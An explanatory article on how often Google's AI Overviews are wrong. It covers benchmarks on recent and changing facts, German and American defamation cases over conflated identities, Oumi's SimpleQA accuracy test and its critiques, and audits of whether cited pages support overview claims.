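Researchers have built sets of questions to get around some of these problems. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) used 200 questions about news from November and December 2025, after the models' training had ended. It used only facts that wouldn't change later, so it tests recent facts but not changing ones. Hu and colleagues took 144 questions with fast-changing answers from three existing sets.

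| Test and model | Without search | With search |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Recent news (Zhang and colleagues)* | | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| *Changing facts (Hu and colleagues)* | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

The first group of models is from 2025 and the second from 2026, but they were asked different questions, so the table doesn't show that progress has stalled. Many questions in the second test come from a set whose writers revised each one until leading models failed it. GPT-5.2 also reached 90% on the news questions with OpenAI's own search tool, so the search setup matters a great deal.

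None of these scores measures how often AI Overviews are wrong. Both tests use hard questions that often require combining information from several pages, and neither includes Gemini 4. Hu and colleagues also had to give Gemini a search tool from OpenAI, because Google's doesn't show which results it returned.

The tests are more useful for showing where the failures occur. In every Gemini 3.1 Pro failure that Hu and colleagues reviewed, the model made a mistake in using the evidence, and only 23% also involved a problem with the search. GPT-5.4 made mistakes in using the evidence in 89% of its failures and had search problems in 28%. Better retrieval alone would therefore have left most of these answers wrong, much as the overview about Hogan was wrong even with a headline about his death below it.

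Even these tests go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers, they found that some were wrong, and in 76% of those cases the correct answer had changed since the reference was written. A system that gave the new answer would have been marked wrong.

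## What happens when it says something false about a person or a company?

An AI Overview can damage someone's reputation even when every page it draws on is accurate. Google's systems may retrieve pages about several people or firms with similar names or circumstances, and the model may describe them as one. Two German courts have treated such text as Google's own statement, but the more detailed ruling is under appeal, and the American cases are still at an early stage.

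### How true facts become a false account

Suppose a dentist called Martin Oakes has a website, and a newspaper once reported the fraud conviction of a used-car salesman with the same name. (Both men are invented.) Before booking an appointment, a patient searches for "Martin Oakes fraud". The dentist's website matches the name and the newspaper report matches the whole query, so the system may retrieve both.

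An AI Overview may draw on two pages about different men named Martin Oakes, one a dentist and the other convicted of fraud. Neither page mentions the other man, because its author had no reason to think of him. The model has to tell the men apart using details such as their town or occupation. If it misses those details, it may write that the dentist has a conviction for fraud.

Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation". Unlike the false answers about Daejon Love, it can happen without anyone lying. Famous people are probably at less risk, partly because the Knowledge Graph can distinguish them from their namesakes. Including "fraud" in a search adds to the risk by favouring pages about the man who committed it.

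In a list of links, the dental practice and the court report would at least appear as separate results. The overview removes that clue.

### The Munich publisher

The best-documented case concerns a Munich publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes as GeraMond. Readers can follow the error from the query to the finished text in the judgment of LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts.

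On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It named other companies in brackets as if they were connected with the publisher, listed the features of the alleged scam, and advised readers what to do about it.

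A second search six days later produced a similar text with a new accusation that the publisher charged customers for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never taken place. The court traced the claim to an article in which a law firm warned about a different business. Both overviews linked to the article, but it didn't mention the publisher.

The accusation may well have been true of the business the lawyers were writing about. Google also showed the court real complaints about the publisher, in reviews from customers who were unhappy with their subscriptions and the service. But none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. Only the overview did, by presenting a warning about one business and complaints about another as a single case of fraud.

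On 28 May 2026, the court issued an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The injunction isn't limited to Germany. The publishers lost on two points. The court didn't consider the claim that they worked with a debt collector damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't disproved it. They had also complained about a sentence that wasn't in either overview.

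### Is Google a search engine or an author?

German law distinguishes between someone who makes a harmful statement, who is directly liable, and someone who only helps it spread. Search engines normally belong in the second group. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that they don't have to check pages before linking to them, and that they have to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation of the law.

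Search engines were given that protection because people could find little on the internet without them, and because a search engine can't investigate the claims on millions of pages whose authors it doesn't know. Google argued that it should also cover overviews because they automatically display other people's information.

The Munich court disagreed, mainly because the overview contained claims that weren't in any of its sources. The court also noted that the text had its own wording and structure, including the opening "Yes" and the advice at the end. It held Google responsible for the system's output because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

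The court thought the practical reasons didn't apply either. People can use the internet perfectly well with a list of links and no overview. And Google can check an overview against the pages it was based on, without contacting whoever wrote them.

The court also considered what would happen to the publisher if Google won. The publisher couldn't sue the law firm, whose article was about someone else. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a false statement that took some work to disprove could stay online with nobody responsible for it. This argument for holding Google responsible is strong in cases of mistaken identity, where the source pages are often accurate. It is weaker when an overview repeats a lie from a website, since the victim can then pursue the website.

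In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a commentary on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability unusual. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) defends that theory by comparing an overview to a newspaper article. An overview and an article both rewrite other people's words, and somebody has to choose what to include.

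The ruling doesn't settle when Google has to start checking. The court was willing to consider a duty that begins only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. A duty to investigate complaints would mostly require more staff and better procedures, while a duty to check every overview in advance could make the feature impractical for searches about people and companies.

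### Do links and warnings protect Google?

Google also argued that sensible users can see the links, understand that the information comes from other websites, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users may be able to check an overview, but that doesn't make a false statement in it lawful.

German courts already hold that a newspaper publisher can be liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The Munich court thought the same reasoning applied to the overview, because it made sense without the links and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

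The evidence on clicks supports the court on this point, since people rarely open the sources cited in an overview. Even so, Google repeated after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The effect of a clear warning is less certain. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* concludes that labelling a text as AI-generated doesn't shift the duty to check it onto the reader. That probably follows from the comparison with headlines. But the court didn't discuss a prominent warning that the answer may be wrong, and it gave the lack of any such sign as one of its reasons. Google could argue in a later case that a notice beside the text makes a difference.

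Freedom of expression didn't protect the overview either. The court classed the phrase about dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unfair opinions, but this one rested on a connection that didn't exist. The court also gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. The judgment accepts that Google can rely on freedom of expression in principle, so ASIS International, an association of security professionals, goes too far when it summarises the ruling as a finding that AI statements have no free speech protection.

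Google told reporters that it would appeal, that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate, and that they are designed to reflect information on the web. The last point is an odd defence here, since the damaging connection wasn't on any of the linked pages. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal in mid-June and noted that the court isn't a high-level one. A higher court could still reject the reasoning.

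### The Aachen professor and other German cases

The second German ruling against Google concerned AI Mode, not an AI Overview, and the mistake was a much simpler case of mistaken identity. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June. In August, a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name and the German word for a suspension from work. AI Mode reported that he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction, and had been involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

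The regional court in Aachen prohibited three versions of the text on 24 September 2026. It adopted the Munich court's view that an AI search makes new statements of its own, and gave particular weight to Google's refusal to act after two complaints. It also wrote that Google would have learned that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

This is a risky way to check a complaint because a language model may also change a correct answer in response to a false objection, such as one from a convicted fraudster who claims that the newspaper meant someone else. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable. The Aachen court's order is provisional, and Google can still object to it and ask for a hearing.

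Google has done better in two other cases. In September 2025, a court in Frankfurt rejected a complaint from plastic surgeons about an overview of a medical procedure. The court accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview, but found that this one wasn't false when read in full, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

In the other case, a perfume company objected on trademark grounds to AI-generated texts that recommended cheaper imitations of its products and linked to the sellers. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin decided in Google's favour (LG Berlin II, 2026). SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, explains that the Berlin court saw the texts as a search format in which each statement linked to a matching result. The court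 also thought users would understand that Google wasn't selling perfume.

The two rulings are compatible, as SKW Schwarz argues. The Berlin texts stayed close to their sources, while the Munich overviews added something that no source contained. If higher courts adopt that distinction, Google's legal protection will depend on how faithfully the model reports the pages, and overviews that confuse one person with another will be the hardest to defend. But the Berlin decision may not help Google much in a defamation case, because trademark law concerns whether Google used a brand to sell something, not whether it made a false statement.

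### Wolf River Electric and the American cases

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota with about 200 employees, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they cancelled because of a Google search. They had read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it.

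Wolf River filed a defamation suit in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. According to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations*, the pages cited in the overview discussed lawsuits in the solar industry, but Wolf River wasn't a defendant in any of them. The overview seems to have repeated the Munich error by attaching true facts about other companies to Wolf River.

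The case is stronger than most American AI defamation suits for two reasons. Customers apparently told the company why they had left, so it has evidence that the false statement harmed it financially. It is also a private business, so it only needs to show that Google was negligent. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is difficult when a machine wrote it.

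No court is known to have decided yet whether Google defamed Wolf River. So far, the two sides have argued about where to hold the case. Google moved it to federal court, which companies often prefer because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had moved the case too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Wolf River had sent a letter with the original complaint claiming $24.7 million in damages for 2024 alone, so Google had known from the start that the case was large enough for federal court. Bryan sent it back to state court, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

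The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 for $15 million over false statements from its AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to have the case thrown out on 24 July 2026. The suit can continue, but Starbuck has not won it. The case concerns Google's AI more generally, so its relevance to overviews may be limited.

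In the United States, the question of whether Google is a search engine or an author arises under Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The law protects Google when it links to a false article, but it is much harder to apply to a sentence that Google's model wrote, especially one that makes a connection found in none of the sources.

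Air Canada tried a related defence after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. California has since ruled out a version of this argument with AB 316, passed in 2025. According to DLA Piper, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, that the harm was foreseeable, or that the fault was entirely its own.

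### How to get a false overview corrected

Google accepts legal complaints about overviews through an online form. The Munich publishers' lawyers first sent a letter and an email, and Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address. The lawyers then had to resubmit everything through the form.

Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises people to save screenshots that show the search terms, date and time before they complain. The complaint should identify the false statement and explain what is true. Supporting documents help, although a sworn statement can be enough for an interim order in Germany. Anyone who wants such an order should act quickly, since a court may decide that the case isn't urgent if they waited for months.

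Contacting the websites behind the overview may also be worthwhile, but only if they contain the mistake. The dentist Martin Oakes could hardly ask a newspaper to withdraw a true report about a car dealer. At most, he could ask it to add the other man's age or town, which might help the model distinguish the two men. As an individual in the EU, he may also be able to use data protection law, which the Munich court held doesn't cover companies.

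The German cases suggest how long a correction takes, though two people with lawyers and a court case aren't a representative sample. In Munich, a search eight days after the first complaint still produced much the same accusations. After three weeks, Google asked for more information. Sometime before the judgment, the overviews changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

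Google said the change came from machine learning and argued that the problem was over. The court wasn't convinced, because Google couldn't rule out the old claims returning and hadn't made a binding promise to prevent it. Because the text changes from one search to the next, a person who has complained needs to repeat the search on different days and with different wording.

In the Aachen case, Google declined to act after the doctor's first complaint on 28 August, and a lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help. The court issued its order 27 days after the first complaint, which is fast for a court, but patients or employers could have seen a conviction wrongly attributed to him in the meantime.

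## How often is the answer wrong?

In the best-known test of their accuracy, AI Overviews gave a wrong answer about 15% of the time in October 2025 and about 9% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The AI company Oumi ran the test for The New York Times.

All the questions came from SimpleQA, so the results are a decent guide to how accurate overviews are on obscure facts, but nobody outside Google knows how often they are wrong in everyday use.

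### How Oumi ran the test

Oumi's software typed each question into Google through a browser. When an overview appeared, the software opened the full text, took a screenshot and saved the links. Another program turned the screenshot into text. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer.

When no overview appeared, the software waited a minute and searched again, sometimes several times. The 91% therefore applies only to the overviews that appeared. The retries may have made overviews look slightly worse than they are. If an overview appeared only on the fourth attempt, Google's systems may have rated it less reliable, and most people would have searched once and never seen it. This is speculation, because Webb, who describes the method for Oumi, doesn't report how many questions needed a retry.

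Search Engine Land and other outlets report that Oumi tested 4,326 searches, the number of questions in SimpleQA. But in Webb's breakdown, the 91% for February comes from 1,609 of them. Oumi also wanted to check the citations, so it kept only the overviews in which every link led to a specific passage that the software could find. Of those, 1,472 had the right answer and 137 didn't.

With a sample of that size, chance alone could shift the result by about 1.4 percentage points either way. The loss of 2,717 questions is a bigger concern, because Overviews with links to specific passages may be either more accurate or less accurate than the rest.

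The improvement between the two rounds is also less certain than it looks. Only 158 questions produced a usable overview both times, and wrong answers to those fell from 11% to 6%, or from about 17 to nine or ten. This agrees with the overall trend, but a difference of seven or eight answers could be due to chance.

The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, but GPT-5 graded only the answer to the question. According to Search Engine Land, one overview gave the correct age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that overview counted as correct.

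### What SimpleQA asks

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the set. People OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote questions that each had a single, indisputable answer that was not supposed to change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed or if their sources came from fewer than two websites.

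One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Another is who the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira). About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people's names.

This makes SimpleQA a fair test of niche facts. At least two people found each answer on the web, so when an overview gets one wrong, the cause is usually not a lack of sources.

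The question set is a poor sample of ordinary searches. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found 119 questions in it about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The set has no questions about how to clear weeds from a lawn or why onions make people cry, yet Xu and colleagues found that questions starting with "how" and "why" were the most likely to produce an overview.

Overviews probably do better than they did on SimpleQA when thousands of pages give the same answer to an ordinary question. But SimpleQA leaves out data voids and changing facts, which are among the hardest cases. OpenAI has also published the questions and answers, so a model could have seen some of them in training or found them through a search. The error rate in everyday use could be lower or higher than 9%, depending on the mix of questions.

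### Are the reference answers wrong?

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", and Google has raised three objections to it. One is that SimpleQA contains errors, so GPT-5 may have marked some correct overviews as wrong.

OpenAI had already looked for such errors. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a third trainer and examined every answer that didn't match the reference answer. In 28 cases (2.8%), the question or its reference answer was at fault. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years, and reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

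The true share may be higher. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, went through SimpleQA to make a cleaner version. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left, and they discarded 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That rate is probably too high for SimpleQA as a whole, because they had favoured questions that several leading models got wrong. Such questions are more likely to have a wrong reference answer, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

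Their cleaned-up set, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions, and Google told Oumi it prefers this set. Webb replies that the choice hardly matters because Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets. Webb also questions whether Oumi needed to test Google's product on Google's own dataset.

Haas and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original set and 55.6 on the new one. These similar totals don't show that the errors were harmless, because the new set combined two changes that nearly cancelled out. Removing doubtful questions, correcting answers and allowing a margin of error for numbers raised the model's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then removed 73 questions that every leading model had answered correctly, which made the set harder again and brought the score back down.

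Errors in the reference answers also matter more for an accurate system. Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory, would have failed many of the flawed questions anyway. A system that finds the right answer nearly every time makes few real mistakes, so flawed questions account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. If 2.8% of the questions in Oumi's sample were flawed and the overviews were marked wrong on every one, their real error rate would be a little under 6%.

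But some of those flaws may have raised the overviews' score. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If the trainers copied a mistake from Wikipedia and the overview repeated it, GPT-5 would have marked the wrong answer as right.

Oumi could test much of this without running new searches, by grading its saved overviews against the corrected answers for the questions that appear in both sets.

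### Can one AI grade another?

Google also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct, and an advanced version of HallOumi, Oumi's own model, checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, and The Decoder both present Google's objection as being about HallOumi, although HallOumi did not judge correctness.

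Marking the answers was much easier than producing them. For the question about Comrie's marriage, GPT-5 only had to check whether the overview named Akiko Kumahira. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that OpenAI's judge model had marked by the same method, and disagreed with two of its marks.

An overview can be harder to mark than an answer that is just a name, though. Haas and colleagues had a judge model mark each answer ten times and found that its marks varied when an answer was long, hedged or only roughly right. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour, which could be marked right or wrong depending on how strict the marking is.

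The third trainer's check provides another estimate of these mistakes. OpenAI's judge model had failed 15 of that trainer's 1,000 answers even though they were right. With the 28 flawed questions also counted against them, a person who made no mistakes would have scored about 96%. Measured against 96% instead of 100%, Oumi's 91% would mean that the overviews were wrong only 4 or 5% of the time. GPT-5 is newer than the model OpenAI used and probably makes fewer marking mistakes, so 5 or 6% may be a better guess. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that 9% is more likely to be too high than too low for questions of this kind.

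Webb replies that judge models are standard practice, including at Google, and that people at Oumi checked a sample of the judgements by hand. Webb is right about Google. Haas and colleagues used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to mark Gemini's answers, so the objection would apply equally to the benchmark Google prefers.

The hand checks are less convincing. Webb gives error rates for HallOumi, based on a sample of 25 overviews, but none for the model that judged correctness. Webb also calls that model GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, presumably by mistake.

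Webb reports only two outcomes, correct and incorrect, but SimpleQA's rules include a third, "not attempted", for responses that give no answer. The 9% may therefore include some of these, which would be much less harmful than overviews that state a wrong date as fact.

### Do people search for these things?

Google's remaining objection is that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid".

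This is the best of the three objections, and Oumi hasn't really answered it. Webb deals with it together with the errors in SimpleQA, but the comparison of scores on the two sets is relevant only to the errors. Google's preferred alternative, SimpleQA Verified, doesn't solve the problem either. Its questions come from SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues selected them partly for being difficult. They added variety and corrected mistakes, but they didn't make the questions more like ordinary searches.

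Google is in a much better position to do that because it knows what people type. It could take a random sample of searches that produced an overview, have people check the answers and publish the result. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, complained to Ortiz that Google disputes Oumi's figures but has published no comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own. Outsiders have to choose their own questions and type them into the ordinary search box, which Sap called "unfortunately, the only option we have".

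### Google's own figure of 28%

News reports about Oumi's test often add that Google's own data show a much higher error rate. Chandler (2026) writes in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* that Gemini 3 gives incorrect information in 28% of queries, though it does better when combined with Google's search engine.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly without search. The other 28% includes wrong answers and any questions it declined to answer. This result doesn't apply to AI Overviews, which use search.

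Google says that answers based on a web search are more accurate than answers from the model alone. Haas and colleagues report that models achieve "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools such as search, but they don't give a number.

Models with search can get nearly all of these questions right, but overviews got 9% of theirs wrong. Errors in the original SimpleQA probably account for part of the gap. The rest could come from Google having to produce an overview within seconds, perhaps with a weaker version of Gemini. A model in a benchmark can often search several times and read whole pages before it answers.

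Google DeepMind has another test that does include search, but it was designed to be difficult even with web access. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on the test than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at research, but not that an overview about one boxer's birth year is likely to be right.

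### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The most widely repeated claim from the New York Times investigation is that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The figure comes from multiplying the number of Google searches by an error rate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% of the overviews were wrong, people would get about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot used an error rate of 10% and got 57 million.

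But many searches produce no overview, as Ortiz notes. Chandler assumes that half of them do and estimates 225 billion wrong overviews a year, or 616 million a day. The trigger rate that Xu and colleagues measured gives a far lower figure:

| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million |
| 50% | 285 million | 26 million |
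| 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million |

None of these figures was measured directly. One assumes that every search gets an overview, which is false, and another assumes that 50% do. The 13.7% share was measured, but only on trending American searches, whereas the 5 trillion searches are worldwide and include routine ones, such as people looking for their bank's login page.

The 9% is just as doubtful here, because it comes from questions that hardly anyone asks. If overviews on ordinary questions were wrong 3% of the time, to take a purely illustrative figure, the last row of the table would fall from 7 million to about 2.3 million. For many searches, it is also unclear what would count as wrong. An overview about a weedy lawn might contain four good tips and one bad one, and SimpleQA has no rule for marking that.

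Even so, the number of wrong answers is probably large. If AI Overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, fewer than about 1.3% of them would have to be wrong for the total to stay below a million an hour, which would be impressive for a system that reads a few web pages in seconds. "Millions an hour" is therefore a reasonable guess, but "tens of millions" would require Overviews to appear on a large share of searches and to be wrong about as often as they are on obscure questions.

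Bader called the result "misinformation operating at industrial scale". That fairly describes the volume, but in the total, a wrong founding date for a Colombian town counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. The total also includes answers that people scrolled past or didn't believe.

### What would happen if Oumi asked again?

Oumi graded one overview per question in each round, so a 9% error rate could mean that overviews always get the same 9% of questions wrong, or that every question has a 9% chance of a wrong answer each time someone asks it.

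In the first case, searching again doesn't help someone check an answer. In the second, they could search three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate to about 2%. Both kinds of error almost certainly occur. Some mistakes come from a bad page that the system will probably find again, but identical searches can also get different answers within seconds.

When Wei and colleagues asked language models the same questions 100 times, the answers a model gave more often were also more likely to be right. A similar test of overviews would help separate stable mistakes from random ones and show how much of the apparent improvement between October and February was variation from one search to the next.

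Other studies confirm that the pages behind overviews vary. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches about two months apart and found that the links in overviews overlapped by only 18%, compared with 45% for organic results. The overviews still covered mostly the same topics. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that even cosmetic changes to a query could change the sources. The sources for the original and edited queries had a similarity of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 29% lower than when the researchers ran an identical query twice. Different pages can still give the same answer, so these results don't show how often an overview changes from right to wrong.

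### Would people do better with links?

The Decoder points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results. Websites also contain mistakes, and a hurried reader can misread a page as easily as Gemini can. If people using only links got 15% of these questions wrong, overviews with a 9% error rate would be an improvement.

Wei and colleagues found that the third trainer in OpenAI's quality check made 13 mistakes in 1,000 questions, excluding flawed questions and the judge model's mistakes. Seven answers were incomplete, and six contradicted the trainer's own source. This suggests an error rate of 1.3%, far lower than the overviews' real error rate even if that was only 5%.

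However, the comparison makes people look more accurate than they usually are. The trainers answered the questions as a job, and OpenAI had already removed the questions on which two of them disagreed. Someone searching on a phone while waiting for a bus would make more mistakes and might give up before finding the answer.

A better experiment would give people questions with known answers, hide the overviews from a randomly chosen half of the people, and check whether what each person ends up believing is correct. Agarwal and Sen have shown that hiding overviews this way is practical, but they measured clicks and satisfaction, not whether people found the right answer.

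### The version with Gemini 4

Oumi's February test also predates Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which now answers the hardest questions in overviews. No general accuracy test of overviews with that model seems to exist yet. The newest test of AI Overviews, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), covers only health questions and appeared in October, before overviews began using the model.

Running SimpleQA again would be an obvious start, but the results would be hard to attribute to the new model because Google hasn't explained what makes a question hard enough for Hydrogen. The founding date of Motavita, in Colombia, is obscure, but the question is short and clearly worded, so Google's systems might well treat it as easy and send it to another model.

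## Do the pages it cites support what it says?

The cited pages usually support what an AI Overview says, but researchers disagree about how often. Three audits from 2026 found that 11%, 33% and about 43% of the statements they checked had no support in the cited pages. The audits used different kinds of questions and different rules for what counts as support, and the rules probably explain more of the gap than the questions do.

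In each audit, the researchers split the overviews into smaller statements and had a judge model compare these with the cited pages.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Xu and colleagues illustrate the splitting with an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the overview's few lines into 13 atomic claims. One gives the dates and the city, another the two main venues, and another the draft's length of three days. The model's instructions were to put a single fact in each claim, replace pronouns with names, and leave out opinions and advice.

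The splitting isn't perfect. The claim about the dates also contains the city, and the list leaves out ESPN, the first channel the overview named, although it includes ESPN's app and Spanish-language channel. Two people checked the claims from 100 overviews and found that only 24 of the 1,379 were faulty, but 273 facts were missing. So roughly one fact in six never reached the judge, and nobody knows whether those facts had better or worse support than the rest.

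Grok then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. The claim that Artemis II orbits the Moon, for example, got the label "incorrect" because a cited page contradicted it. The right label would have been "ambiguous" if another cited page had described the spacecraft entering orbit, and "omitted" if none of the pages had discussed the route.

Grok gave these labels to 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews:

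| Label | What the judge found in the cited pages | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clear | The claim, stated directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The claim, in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | Something that contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | Pages that disagree about the claim | 1,367 | 1.4% |

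Clear and vague claims count as supported. The other three labels make up the 11.0% that don't.

### One claim in nine

The overviews contained 13 claims on average, so at a rate of 11%, a typical overview could easily have one or two unsupported claims. But the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. In 41.9% of overviews, every claim was supported, compared with about 22% if the unsupported claims had been scattered at random. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported.

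Claims that the cited pages contradict are the most worrying, because most readers will never open the page that could correct them. Claims that the cited pages omit are harder to interpret. One overview listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella music festival, while the cited pages named the festival's own site and StubHub. The claim may have been true, but a reader couldn't confirm it from the links.

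Some claims may also have had support on pages that the crawler did not collect. Xu and colleagues left out the text of social media and video platforms, which often require a login and block automated visitors. About 60% of the omitted and contradicted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

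That is a very generous assumption. If a Facebook post confirmed a claim that another cited page contradicts, the claim would become ambiguous and still count as unsupported. If the unread pages could make only the omitted claims count as supported, the share would fall to about 6.7%.

Grok, the judge, may also have approved some unsupported claims. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with two. Grok had overrated the support both times, once for a claim it labeled clear and once for one it labeled vague. If both claims were unsupported, and so were one in 20 of all the approved claims, the true rate of unsupported claims would be roughly 15%. Two mistakes are too few to rely on, but they are a reason not to treat 11% as an upper limit. The weather queries, however, bias the figure upward, because many of those pages had changed before the crawler reached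 them.

### Oumi's test of the quoted passages

Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in the 1,609 overviews it had tested for accuracy. According to Webb, 33% of the 4,876 claims were unsupported. Of the overviews, 630 (39%) gave the right answer and had no unsupported claims. Another 842 gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim.

Oumi's judge, HallOumi++, was given much less of each page than Grok was. Many links in overviews lead to a particular passage, which the browser highlights when the page opens. Oumi gave the judge that passage and the page's title and address, but not the rest of the text.

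Suppose an overview gives the height of the invented lighthouse at Skerrow Point and the year it was first lit. The link highlights a sentence with the year, and the height appears two paragraphs further down. Grok would have found both facts, but HallOumi++ would have found only the year and should have marked the height as unsupported, even though it is on the page.

Webb acknowledges that Google may give Gemini other parts of the page, or sources it doesn't show the user. The 33% measures how often the passages Google highlighted were not enough to confirm a claim, so it may include claims that Gemini didn't make up.

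The cited pages supported about half of the claims in overviews that got the answer wrong, compared with roughly two thirds in those that got it right. An unsupported claim is therefore a weak sign that the answer is wrong, since most overviews with one still answered the question correctly.

Oumi has published little about how well its judge performs this task. Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives on a sample of 25 accurate overviews. HallOumi++ sorts claims into finer categories, such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", but Webb doesn't explain which of them count as unsupported. That could make a considerable difference, since an overview that calls Paris the capital of France hardly needs a source for it.

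### Agnoli and colleagues' test of the attached link

*Does the Citation Matter?*, the audit of health questions by Agnoli and colleagues, used a narrower rule about which pages could support a statement. Google attaches links to individual paragraphs and bullet points, and the researchers checked each one only against the pages it linked to. A page cited elsewhere in the same overview didn't count, even if it contained the right information.

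In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice mentioned it. The human checkers and the judge model both rated the advice as unsupported.

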